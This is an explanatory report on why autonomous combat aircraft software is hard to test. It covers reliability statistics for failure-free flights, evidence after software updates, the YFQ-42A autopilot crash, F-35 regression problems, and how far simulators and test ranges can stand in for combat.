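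Learned software can also make it less safe to assume that similar situations produce similar behavior. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists sensitivity to small changes in input among the reasons comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. For example, a network may score each possible action and choose the one with the highest score. If turning left scores 0.501 and turning right scores 0.499, a tiny change in the input can make the aircraft turn right instead. Tiny differences between graphics chips sometimes turned a win into a loss for PHANG-MAN, the AlphaDogfight runner-up.

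Written rules have sharp boundaries too. A rule to turn away from any missile closer than 10 km applies at 9.99 km but not at 10.01 km. An engineer can find that boundary by reading the rule and then test both sides of it, but nobody can find all the boundaries in a large neural network by reading it.

A sudden change of action can be harmless, since turning left may be as good as turning right, and the software can correct small errors many times a second. It is dangerous at boundaries where one side leads to a good outcome and the other to a bad one, because a successful test on the good side gives false reassurance about cases on the bad side that look almost identical.

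### Order and timing

Each test in a covering array is a list of settings, which doesn't capture the order or timing of events in a fight. Jamming that begins before the aircraft has found its target creates a different problem from jamming that begins after it has fired. Six events can happen in 720 orders. In a five-minute fight divided into tenths of a second, two events can begin at 9 million combinations of times.

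Testers can handle some of this by treating choices and times as extra factors. The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors, according to NIST, so adding factors requires few extra tests. Colbourn's 45-test design can include all twenty starting factors and the opponent's ten choices. It would cover every pair of those choices, such as a climb in the second round and a shot in the ninth.

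Adding settings greatly increases the number of tests needed. If testers allowed two events to begin at any of fifty moments instead of five, covering every pair of times would take at least 2,500 tests. A trick may also need more than six steps. If an ambush works only after the enemy makes seven particular choices in a row, an enemy choosing at random would make them once in 78,125 attempts on average.

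### An opponent who looks for the gap

The weather might produce a dangerous combination of conditions once in a million flights, but an enemy who discovered that combination could try to recreate it in every fight. Testers who estimate a failure rate from ordinary flying can therefore badly underestimate the rate in a war.

The AlphaDogfight Trials showed how much a program's success depends on its opponent. PHANG-MAN never lost to the expert pilot it faced, but one of its own component networks beat it in about a quarter of their fights. PHANG-MAN had also learned to take head-on shots that pilots normally avoid. An enemy that trained a program against a CCA's software might find equally unfamiliar ways to beat the CCA.

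That search would be difficult without a copy of the software, because the enemy would have to learn from a limited number of encounters and could use only weaknesses it could trigger with real aircraft. But it could use one discovery many times. Unlike human pilots, who differ in skill and habits, hundreds of CCA running the same software would share the same weakness until somebody corrected it.

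Enemies also buy new weapons and change their tactics, and the Department of Defense warns that such changes can make the original test requirements obsolete. The aircraft's own users can also make them obsolete. For example, crews worked out how to hit moving vehicles with the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb meant for fixed targets such as buildings. If a squadron finds a similarly new use for a CCA, earlier tests may cover little of it.

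### What counting cannot settle

Counting the possible situations supports the claim that nobody can run every case, but not the separate claims that nobody can list every relevant case or that nobody can prove anything about the software without running cases.

The impossibility of testing every situation is weak evidence of whether a system deserves trust. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, far more than the 9 × 10²⁷ engagements in the example. Nobody has tried them all, but people rely on such circuits because their structure is simple enough for engineers to prove that they add correctly.

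The rules of chess define every possible position, though there are far too many to try. No rules define every situation in a war, so testers can list only the ones they know to consider. In one flight test, the small interceptor built by van Hamersveld and colleagues chased a bird or another aircraft instead of its target. If testers leave birds off their list of factors, they can cover all 4,750 pairs without noticing the omission. Enemies keep their newest jammers and tactics secret, so any list for air combat will almost certainly be incomplete, however many tests the air force runs.

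Engineers can prove some things about the software without running test cases. Suppose the last step in the software replaces every command above 6 g with a command for 6 g. An engineer who checks only that step can prove that the software will never command 7 g, even in a situation that nobody has imagined. The proof covers only the command, so the aircraft may still briefly exceed the limit, as the X-62A did by a fraction of a g in tests of its safety monitor.

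US agencies differ on how widely formal verification, meaning mathematical proof about software, can be applied. NIST's *Autonomous Systems Assurance* lists it among the methods that "cannot be applied" to autonomous systems in complex, changing surroundings. The Department of Defense recommends it alongside physical tests. That advice makes more sense for narrow properties, such as staying within the g-limit. To prove that an aircraft will always recognise a friendly jet or win a fight, engineers would also need an accurate mathematical description of the sensors' errors and of everything the enemy might do.

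## What do a limited number of test flights prove, and does a software change undo it?

A few dozen test flights without a failure can show that an aircraft doesn't fail often, but showing that failures are very rare takes far more flying than testers can fit in before the aircraft enters service. The results also apply only to the software version that flew, which engineers may replace the next day.

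### From clean flights to a failure rate

Suppose an aircraft fails on a fraction p of its flights, and one flight has no effect on the next. Its chance of completing n flights without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an aircraft completes n test flights without a failure, testers rule out any failure rate that would produce such a record less than one time in twenty. The highest rate they can't rule out is called the 95% upper limit. When n is large, this limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 flights without a failure, testers can rule out a failure rate above about 3%, but not one of 2%.

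Short records prove little by this standard. The winning program in the AlphaDogfight Trials beat a human pilot 5–0, but a program that loses 45% of its fights would still win five in a row about one time in twenty. The X-62A's 27 intercepts with the infrared pod are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%, even if there were no failed attempts.

Some failures can happen at any moment, so testers count hours instead of flights. At λ failures per hour, the chance of flying t hours without one is e^(−λt), which drops to 5% when t is about 3/λ. Air forces usually quote aircraft losses per 100,000 flight hours. To show with 95% confidence that the loss rate for a CCA is below one per 100,000 hours, testers would need about 300,000 hours without a loss. The last column below assumes four test aircraft that each fly 500 hours a year.

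| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time for four aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 hours | 300 | about 2 months |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 18 months |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 15 years |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 150 years |

The 500 CCA that the Air Force wants by 2032 would log 300,000 hours in about 14 months at the same flying rate. The Air Force would have that evidence only after it had bought the aircraft and sent them to squadrons.

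Even 300,000 hours would be enough only if no aircraft were lost. One loss would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours. Many good aircraft would therefore fail the test. To have an 80% chance of completing 300,000 hours without a loss, an aircraft would need a true rate of about one loss per 1.3 million hours, 13 times better than the standard.

Testers also run short of flight hours on much simpler equipment. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, describes a new radar warning receiver that the Army flew on two Apache helicopters. The Army flew too few hours to assess the receiver's reliability on longer missions with statistical confidence.

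### The same arithmetic for airliners and cars

Engineers studied this problem for airliners long before anyone built a CCA. The usual requirement for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would have to run one copy for an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail once. Running 10,000 copies at the same time would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

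Butler and Finelli also asked whether testers could save time by extrapolating. Software usually becomes more reliable as engineers fix its faults, so a steady trend might predict the reliability of the final version. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and less than 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

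The later faults take so long to find because testers first meet the faults that cause failures most often. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) describe tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

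Their rule for a program that has never failed is easy to remember. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and it then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 clean hours, the program has a 99% chance of lasting another ten hours, but only an even chance of lasting another 1,000.

The best-known version of the argument concerns self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the same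 fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have a good chance of proving it.

Common failures take less testing to measure than rare ones. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the same hundred cars could check the rate of reported injuries in two months and the rate of reported crashes in one, if none occurred. For autonomous aircraft, 59 intercepts without a miss would let testers rule out a failure rate above 5%, and would take only 18 flights at the X-62A's rate of tests per flight. If a program really wins 60% of its fights, about 150 fights would give testers an 80% chance of showing that it wins more than half.

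A CCA also has a less demanding reliability target than an airliner. Butler and Finelli reserve "ultrareliability" for less than one failure per ten million hours, and a rate of one loss per 100,000 hours is a hundred times higher. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than civil ones, because armed forces accept some risk of malfunction in return for protection from the enemy. Testing alone could establish a rate of one loss per 100,000 hours, but only with a large fleet.

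### Counting what engineers already know

The calculation so far leaves out what engineers learn before the first flight by analysing the aircraft's design, testing its parts and running its software in simulators. Bayesian statistics lets them include that knowledge as a prior, a probability they assign before the flights and then update with the results.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a cautious way to do this for self-driving cars. Assessors seldom know enough to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, but they may be able to defend one statement, such as "we are 90% sure that the failure rate is below this goal". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

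Applied to a CCA, the method works as follows. Let q be the engineers' initial confidence that the aircraft suffers at most one loss per million hours. The pessimistic assumption is that a good aircraft only just meets that goal, while a bad one has a rate barely above one loss per 100,000 hours, which makes it as hard as possible to expose. After t hours without a loss, the probability that the aircraft is good is

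q e^(−t/1,000,000) / [q e^(−t/1,000,000) + (1 − q) e^(−t/100,000)].

To raise this to 95%, testers need the following hours:

| Initial confidence | Failure-free hours needed | Time for four aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 327,000 | 164 years |
| 80% | 173,000 | 87 years |
| 90% | 83,000 | 42 years |
| 95% | none | none |

Prior evidence can therefore greatly reduce the number of test flights needed. For cars, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) gives an example in which it cuts RAND's 275 million miles to 69 million. But in the CCA example, engineers who are 95% sure at the start need no flights, which shows how much of the conclusion can come from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini made this point in 1993 with the example of an observer who tests a program for 1,000 hours. To conclude that the program will probably run for a million hours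 without failing, the observer has to believe so before the test begins.

The prior therefore needs good evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings a car to a stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. They would also check how often similar systems passed the same verification but later proved faulty. Engineers have decades of experience with flight controls to draw on for such an estimate, but almost none with mission software that chooses tactics.

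A crash early in the programme can sharply reduce engineers' confidence that the aircraft is good. In one example, that confidence falls from 90% to about 47%.

### When the calculation applies

All these figures hold only if the trials are independent, the test conditions represent those in service, and the software stays the same.

Test flights are often far from independent. The X-62A made its 27 intercepts in eight flights against the same type of aircraft. If the attempts within each flight always succeeded or failed together, the 27 intercepts would count as only eight trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from about 10% to 31%. Four CCA with the same software flying through the same jamming are also closer to one trial than to four.

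Programs written by different people tend to fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would have, probably because some inputs were hard for everyone. An air force therefore can't assume that three suppliers' programs would fail in different situations. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that assessors don't need to assume that tests are independent. Near-identical tests would still add little information.

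Test conditions matter at least as much. Suppose the four test aircraft completed 300,000 hours without a loss, but faced jamming for only 1% of that time. They would have flown 3,000 hours under jamming, enough to rule out only a loss rate above one per 1,000 hours in those conditions. If they never faced jamming, the flights would provide no direct evidence of how they perform under it. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody could test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it would be in another.

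The assumption that the software stays the same seldom holds during development. For example, engineers kept changing the X-62A's software during its 21 test flights up to September 2023. Twenty-one flights of one version without a failure would put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 13%. If engineers had changed the software after every flight, each version would have had only one flight, and one flight without a failure rules out only failure rates above 95%. The actual limit lies between these figures, because successive versions share most of their code.

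### The YFQ-42A crash

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off near an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot, which miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software, technical authorities endorsed the change after a joint review with the Air Force, and flights resumed by 21 May.

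The YFQ-42A's autopilot had made only about 43 flights, according to David Alexander, who runs General Atomics' aircraft business, in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026). The company designed this "fighter autopilot" to handle sharp turns without overstressing the airframe. Alexander said the standard autopilot had flown 9.3 million hours on nearly 700,000 sorties, but on long-endurance drones that don't make hard manoeuvres.

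Trimble calls it a non-linear inversion autopilot. Software of this type works backwards through a mathematical model of the aircraft, from the motion that the operator or the mission software commands to the control movements that should produce it. If the model has the wrong weight or centre of gravity, the control movements will be wrong. An autopilot that underestimated the weight by 10% would command about 10% too little lift. Without correction, the aircraft would be 12 m below its intended path after five seconds. Autopilots normally correct such errors by measuring how the aircraft actually moves, but just after take-off the aircraft has little height in which to do this. General Atomics' statement doesn't give the size of the error.

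The 9.3 million hours were evidence about the old autopilot on the old aircraft. They also showed that the company could build a dependable autopilot, but gave no direct evidence that the new one would calculate a fighter's centre of gravity correctly.

Alexander gave the figure of 43 flights after flying had resumed, so it may cover flights before and after the repair, and he didn't say whether it includes the crash. If one of the 43 flights ended in a crash, the 90% confidence interval for the crash rate runs from about one in 800 flights to one in nine. Even 43 flights without a failure would have ruled out only failure rates above about 7%.

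The fault was in the autopilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) notes that the autopilot is separate from the mission software that Shield AI and Collins are developing. There is no sign that the mission software played any part, so the crash is poor evidence about the risks of software that chooses tactics.

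Colonel Helfrich, the Air Force's fighter acquisition chief, described the crash as "failing forward" in a programme set up to learn. That is a reasonable defence of testing an uncrewed aircraft hard, since finding the fault destroyed an aircraft but killed no one. But a short programme tends to find only common faults. Forty-three flights have about a 10% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in 400 flights.

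*YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported on 1 December that the aircraft had since done something more demanding, firing an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay at a digital target over the Mojave. Releasing the missile, which weighs roughly 160 kg, changes the aircraft's weight and probably shifts its centre of gravity, so the launch was also a small test of the kind of calculation that had gone wrong in April.

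### What software updates did to the F-35

The F-35 provides the most detailed public record of how repeated changes affect a combat aircraft's software. Its software combines sensor data and supports the use of weapons, as a CCA's must. However, a pilot flies the F-35 and chooses its tactics, so its record doesn't show how well mission autonomy works. If updates break such software functions in an aircraft with a large test organisation and many years of flying, a new aircraft is unlikely to avoid the same problem.

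DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, a chapter of the March 2026 report, compares the last three software versions for the aircraft's older computers:

| Version | Iterations planned | Iterations needed | First developmental flight to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | 13 months |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | 13 months |
| 30R08 | 3 | at least 13 | more than 45 months |

The programme had planned to release 30R08 in March 2023. In February 2024 the operational testers stopped testing it because it was unstable and had critical deficiencies. They resumed limited testing that October, but full operational tests didn't begin until September 2025.

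In the year to September 2025, testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on 30R08, six of them in the most serious category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E calls this a sign of "inadequate integration and regression testing". It also notes that the latest version was more stable.

In regression testing, engineers repeat earlier tests after a change to check that what worked still works. A change to one function can break another because the two share data, memory or processor time. For example, if new radar software takes a few milliseconds longer to run, a program that displays missile warnings may start to miss its deadlines, even though nobody has changed its code.

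At the X-62A's rate, flying the 45 pairwise tests from the twenty-factor example for each of thirteen iterations would take more than 170 flights. Developers therefore repeat most tests on the ground and fly only a selection. This saves time but makes them more likely to miss a fault that appears only in the air.

The problem also occurs outside the F-35. DOT&E's annual report covers a system that distributes encryption keys for military equipment, including identification friend or foe (IFF). The system could send keys over a network until an upgrade broke the connections.

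Moving existing functions to new hardware can cause trouble too. The F-35 programme planned to run the older aircraft's capabilities on a more powerful set of computers, displays and memory called Technology Refresh 3. The new combination was so unstable that developers switched off some combat functions the older aircraft already had. By the end of September 2025, the manufacturer had delivered 158 aircraft with the new hardware but was yet to deliver a combat-capable one to the US services.

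This experience is relevant to the CCA plan to let mission software move between aircraft. With three competing programs and two types of aircraft, testers have to check timing and behaviour in six combinations.

The F-35 also shows how failures can go uncounted. When its mission systems become unstable, the pilot may have to restart them in flight, which DOT&E warns could have severe consequences in combat. The maintenance system can't record these restarts automatically, and pilots have often failed to report them, so the official reliability figures don't fully reflect the problem. The upper limit of 3/n assumes that testers count every failure, so a missed restart makes the software look more reliable than it is.

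A CCA has no pilot on board to notice a frozen system and restart it. Its software would have to detect the fault and recover, or the operator would have to do so over a data link that an enemy may be jamming. But its computers could log every restart automatically, as DOT&E recommends for the F-35.

The F-35 record is a limited guide to CCAs because it comes from one large programme that was changing its computers and software at the same time, and a CCA's software may be smaller and easier to update. The test office has published no comparable count of regressions for a CCA, so outsiders cannot tell whether the newer aircraft are doing better.

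### What evidence survives a change

Measurements of the engine, the airframe and the radar's range remain valid after a software change if the new code can't affect them. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this claim is believable only if the parts interact in simple ways that engineers understand, for example because critical functions run on separate hardware or in protected memory.

If flight autonomy is separate from mission autonomy, the Air Force can replace the mission software and the flight software's test record should still count, as long as the new program gives similar commands. If the old program flew gentle patrols and the new one commands hard turns, the flight software will face conditions that earlier flights barely tested.

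An engineer can trace which parts of a program use a changed rule, but retraining a neural network may adjust every parameter, so no part of the network is certain to behave as before. Zhao and colleagues treat a thoroughly retrained network as a new version with its own unknown failure rate, and link that rate to the old version's through the assessor's belief about how the two compare.

Suppose earlier flights have made engineers 95% sure that the old version of the software meets its target, and they are 90% sure that the new version is at least as reliable. The chance that either belief is wrong is at most 5% plus 10%, so they can be at least 85% sure that the new version meets the target. More flights of the old version could raise this minimum to 90% at most, because they don't test the change.

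Confidence in the change itself is hard to justify. The developer's past success helps a little. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no opinion and sees a method succeed n times out of n should expect the next success with probability

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

After four good updates in a row, the estimated chance that the next one will also be good is five in six, or about 83%. The paper also warns that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do. In some large systems with a long history of repairs, each new fix eventually became as likely to make the software worse as better.

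The new version therefore needs test flights of its own. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for self-driving cars, because a long trend of improvement doesn't guarantee that the next version will be better. A few flights can be enough to catch obvious damage from the change. Thirty clean flights rule out any new fault that causes a failure in more than about one flight in ten. The old record can be evidence that failures were rare before the change, but only long use will show whether the change added new rare faults.

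Researchers are still working out the limits of such reasoning. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes a cautious Bayesian method for reusing evidence about self-driving vehicles after their circumstances change. An air force could use a similar method when it moves a CCA from a test range to a war zone, but it would first have to estimate how much harder combat is than the tests.

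After a software change, the tests usually remain more useful than their old results. Testers can run each new version through every scenario that has ever exposed a fault. They can also replay recorded sensor data to check whether the new software still finds and identifies the same aircraft. Replay works well for testing perception because the correct answer stays the same. It is less useful for testing tactics because, if the old program turned right and the new one turns left, the recording no longer shows what the sensors would have measured or how the opponent would have responded.

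## How far can simulators and test ranges stand in for combat?

To test tactics, engineers need an opponent that reacts to what the aircraft does, and they usually have to simulate one. In March 2026, DOT&E wrote that live operational testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible". Safety, secrecy, cost and logistics limit what an air force can do on a range. Testers won't fire live missiles at a crewed jet to see whether the pilot escapes, and switching on a new jammer outdoors risks revealing it to foreign listeners.

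Simulators are also much faster. On a desktop computer, Sun and Tan's research simulator, BVR Sim, runs a one-on-one fight about 104 times faster than real time, so a five-minute fight takes about three seconds. At that speed, one copy could run 316,000 fights, enough to cover every group of six settings in the twenty-factor example, in about ten and a half days. Making a simulator accurate enough to trust is harder than making it fast. BVR Sim couldn't represent many of those tests properly, because its simulation of jamming and weather is incomplete.

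### Verification, validation and accreditation

The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) defines three steps. In verification, engineers check that the simulation does what its designers specified, for instance that a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance. In validation, they determine how accurately the simulation represents the real world for a particular use. Accreditation is the official decision that the simulation is acceptable for that use. A simulation can pass verification and still fail validation if the specification is wrong.

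Accreditation for one use doesn't carry over to another. A simulator may be good enough to teach pilots how to direct CCA but far too crude to predict how many CCA an enemy would shoot down. The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether models of foreign forces are valid.

To validate a simulator, testers set up the same situation in the air and on the computer and compare a measurable result, such as the distance at which a radar first detects a target. Suppose the radar detects the target at an average of 60 km in the simulator and 57 km in real flights, with single flights typically varying by 5 km. After four flights, the real average is uncertain by about 2.5 km, so the difference could easily be chance. If the average is still 57 km after 25 flights, the uncertainty is 1 km, and the simulator almost certainly overstates the radar's detection range.

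Testers can estimate in advance how many flights they need. For an 80% chance of detecting an error of size d, at the usual 5% significance level, they need about

n = 7.84 × (σ/d)²

flights, where σ is the typical variation between flights. With σ = 5 km and d = 3 km, that is about 22 flights. To detect an error half as large, they need about 87. These figures cover one measurement in one set of conditions.

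The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) forbids validating a simulation with the data used to build or tune it. If engineers adjust a simulated radar until it gives the 57 km found in 25 flights, its agreement with those flights proves little, and they need new flights to validate it. The manual also distinguishes random error, which shrinks as data accumulate, from systematic error, which doesn't. If all the flights took place over a calm sea, more flights there won't show whether the simulation is inaccurate over mountains.

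### Where the flight data run out

Testers need the simulator most for situations they can't fly, where they can't make these comparisons. They may check it against flights with friendly jets over a quiet range, then rely on it for fights against an enemy's newest aircraft under heavy jamming. The reasoning is partly circular, because testers use good agreement in the easy cases as the reason to trust the simulator in the hard ones.

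This is not always a serious problem, because testers can extrapolate from physical laws, as the manual allows. If they have measured how far away a radar detects a large drone, they can use the fourth-power rule to calculate that it will detect an aircraft reflecting a thousandth as much energy at about 18% of that distance. Radio waves behave the same way for both sides, but no physical law predicts how an enemy has programmed a jammer or when enemy pilots will turn back, so those parts of the model depend on intelligence and guesswork.

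Where live data are missing, testers can vary the assumptions to see which ones change the result, compare the simulation with a more detailed one, or ask experts to review it. The Department of Defense requires testers to explain the limitations and warns that the lack of data may rule out accreditation for some conditions. If accreditation officials apply the rule strictly, they may have no accredited simulation of the fights that matter most, but if they are lenient, the accreditation depends largely on expert opinion.

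Testers can also validate a simulation in parts, checking the radar in a laboratory and the missile in separate firings, but the combined simulation can be wrong even when each part is accurate. For example, if one model outputs height above sea level and the next uses it as height above the ground, each can pass its own tests, but over a plateau 1,500 m high the combined simulation will be wrong by 1,500 m. Under DOT&E guidance, checking that the complete simulation represents the real system is therefore more important than validating every part. For a large air battle, testers may have no real-world data to compare with the complete simulation.

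### The Joint Simulation Environment

In the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) at Patuxent River in Maryland, pilots sit in cockpit simulators surrounded by domed displays and fight computer-modelled enemies. The F-35 programme needed the JSE to finish the aircraft's initial operational test. AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test centre, describes it as a supplement to open-air testing.

The Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) took far longer to build than planned. A government team took over the simulation work from Lockheed Martin in 2015 and expected to finish in 2017. *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, in DOT&E's 2021 report, found that the schedule had slipped by nearly a year for every year that passed. The team had underestimated how hard it would be to combine Lockheed Martin's digital aircraft, called "F-35 In-A-Box", with the other models and to accredit the result. To validate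 the JSE, engineers compared both its parts and the whole simulation with F-35 flight-test data.

An executive committee accredited the F-35 simulator "with limitations" on 1 September 2023. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for that year, the simulator still had 65 known deficiencies, some in the aircraft model and others in the battlespace and the models of friendly and enemy forces. DOT&E reviewed the workarounds and judged that the tests would be adequate. By 21 September, pilots had completed 64 trials: 11 in defence against aircraft, 22 against cruise missiles, and 31 attacks on enemy aircraft, air defences and other targets.

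Those trials included modern threats that the JSE was built to simulate because open-air ranges don't have them. Without those threats on a range, the team could compare the simulated F-35 with real F-35s but couldn't compare the simulated battles with real ones. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, based on years of open-air missions and live weapon firings as well as simulation. The number of deficiencies is a poor measure of their importance, since one serious error in an enemy missile model could matter more than dozens of minor ones.

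Updating the JSE has also been slow. In August 2024, engineers began adding a model of the F-35 with its 30R08 software, which had first flown in December 2021. Under the plan DOT&E described in March 2026, a first version would arrive in the last quarter of 2025 after only limited regression testing. Formal accreditation would follow in early fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, and would take until July to September 2027 to cover both Patuxent River and a new site at Nellis. For about a year, pilots could fly the new model but testers couldn't use it for operational test trials. The planned accreditation came about five years after the software's first flight, although faults in the software caused much of that delay.

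CCA testers can't wait that long, because suppliers compete in six-month rounds. But they can connect the actual mission software to a simulator, so a new version of the software doesn't require a new model of it. They still need models of the airframe, the sensors and the enemy. A new version that flies more aggressively than the old one may enter conditions in which those models are poor.

NAVAIR's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft hone tactics in Joint Simulation* describes a demonstration in the JSE, reported in January 2026, in which F-35 pilots used touch-screen tablets to control several simulated CCA. NAVAIR says pilots can fly more sorties in the JSE in a week than on open-air ranges in a year. The extra practice should help them learn how to direct uncrewed aircraft. How well the simulation predicts the way a real CCA would fight depends on the accuracy of the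 CCA model, which the announcement doesn't discuss.

### What the ranges lack

Better ranges would reduce the need to extrapolate. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the March 2026 report, lists many shortages, starting with airspace. Modern weapons and sensors reach well beyond the limits of open-air ranges. If two groups of jets start 100 km apart and fight for five minutes at 250 metres per second, each jet can cover 75 km, so a range that gives both sides room to turn and run would have to be about 250 km long.

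The Pentagon also has too few aircraft that can convincingly play an enemy. The test office wants these aircraft to have electronically steered radars linked to digital jammers, along with infrared sensors and data links. A CCA that beats an older jet in an exercise may have won only because the jet's older radar detected it late. Testers need full-size target aircraft that resemble modern fighters on radar, and more transmitters to recreate the crowded radio signals of a war.

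Simulation can't easily fill these gaps, because rival countries are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon is developing validated models of them. Recent electronic-warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models validated by US intelligence agencies for operational testing. The JSE needs more types of friendly and enemy aircraft, weapons and radio transmitters before it can represent the first night of a war against a comparable power.

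For autonomous systems, DOT&E asks for a "credible synthetic range" where testers can connect real software and flight hardware to a realistic simulated environment. It also wants long-term test areas for uncrewed aircraft, with reserved radio frequencies and instruments to record the tests.

The F-35's history supports some of the test office's complaints about shortages. In 2021, operational testers joined large exercises in Alaska and off the Pacific coast without Open-Air Battle Shaping, a system that combines the movements of real aircraft with modelled weapons. DOT&E reported at the time that the exercises produced less useful data as a result. However, most items on the office's list come without figures, and a test office that wants more money has reason to emphasise shortages.

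Better stand-ins for enemy aircraft would give testers more realistic opponents to fly against and give engineers flight recordings for checking the simulators. The stand-ins would still reflect only what the United States knows about those aircraft, so they couldn't reproduce a jammer that its intelligence agencies haven't discovered.

### Real aircraft against simulated enemies

A cheaper option is to fly real aircraft against simulated opponents. On 11 December 2025, Shield AI's Hivemind mission software flew two BQM-177As, jet-powered drones that the US Navy normally uses as targets, at the Point Mugu Sea Range in California.

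The exercise also included a virtual F/A-18, which led the mission and directed the drones to defend patrol positions, according to NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft*. Two simulated enemy aircraft then tried to enter those areas, and the drones manoeuvred to stop them. In August, the team had flown the BQM-177A under Hivemind for the first time to check the control software and basic behaviours.

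Engineers call this a live, virtual and constructive test. "Live" refers to real aircraft, "virtual" usually to simulators that people operate, and "constructive" to simulated aircraft that a computer controls. Shield AI (2026) calls the enemies at Point Mugu "constructive".

The drones had to cope with real wind, real engine response and the limits of their onboard equipment, and Hivemind had to coordinate two aircraft that could have collided. A ground simulator can only approximate these conditions. The team also tested the Navy's version of A-GRA, the standard interface for mission software. A fault in the software's connection to the aircraft may appear only in flight.

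The flight was good evidence that the software could carry out a cooperative task on real jets, but the enemies existed only as data, so a radar or infrared sensor would have had nothing to detect. The exercise couldn't show whether the drones would have found the intruders, kept track of them in a turn or told them apart from friendly aircraft. Neither account mentions jamming or gives the number of intrusions the drones stopped. A BQM-177A also isn't a CCA, so its turns and fuel use provide little evidence about how a CCA would perform.

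Testers can include some of the sensing in such an exercise. The March 2026 chapter calls for better ways to insert virtual threats into live tests. If the simulation sends the aircraft a finished track, the software doesn't have to build one. If it instead feeds imitation signals into the aircraft's receivers, the software has to detect the target and match the measurements itself, which is a much harder test. However, the signals are only as realistic as the model that generates them.

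Physical targets have a similar weakness. DOT&E says that the BQM-177A, in its usual role, needs better jamming equipment to imitate enemy missiles and provoke realistic responses from a ship's defences. The Navy is adding a new jamming payload called Filthy Buzzard.

### The simulation-to-flight gap

Training learned software depends on simulators even more than testing does, because the software acquires its behaviour there. The difference between how it behaves in that simulator and in a real aircraft is called the simulation-to-flight gap. Two research simulators described in 2026 show where such differences can come from.

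*Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2026) describes AsaGym, which connects machine-learning software to a Brazilian Air Force simulator. In its main exercise, two F-16s fight two others, starting head-on and 20 to 60 nautical miles apart.

| | BVR Sim | AsaGym |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | detailed three-dimensional models of several fighter types | F-16s at constant height |
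| Sensors | radar that can differ by aircraft type | radar, radar warning receiver and data link |
| Learned choices | heading, height, speed and when to fire | heading and speed |
| Opponents | mostly scripted | expert-written rules that don't adapt |
| Main simplifications | incomplete jamming, communications, terrain, weather and countermeasures | no climbing or diving; no comparison with real flight data |

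Brazilian fighter pilots watched recordings of AsaGym's learned tactics and recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training. This is encouraging, but a familiar-looking tactic can still fail in the air. Because the simulation keeps height fixed, the software can't learn to dive into thicker air, where a pursuing missile loses speed faster.

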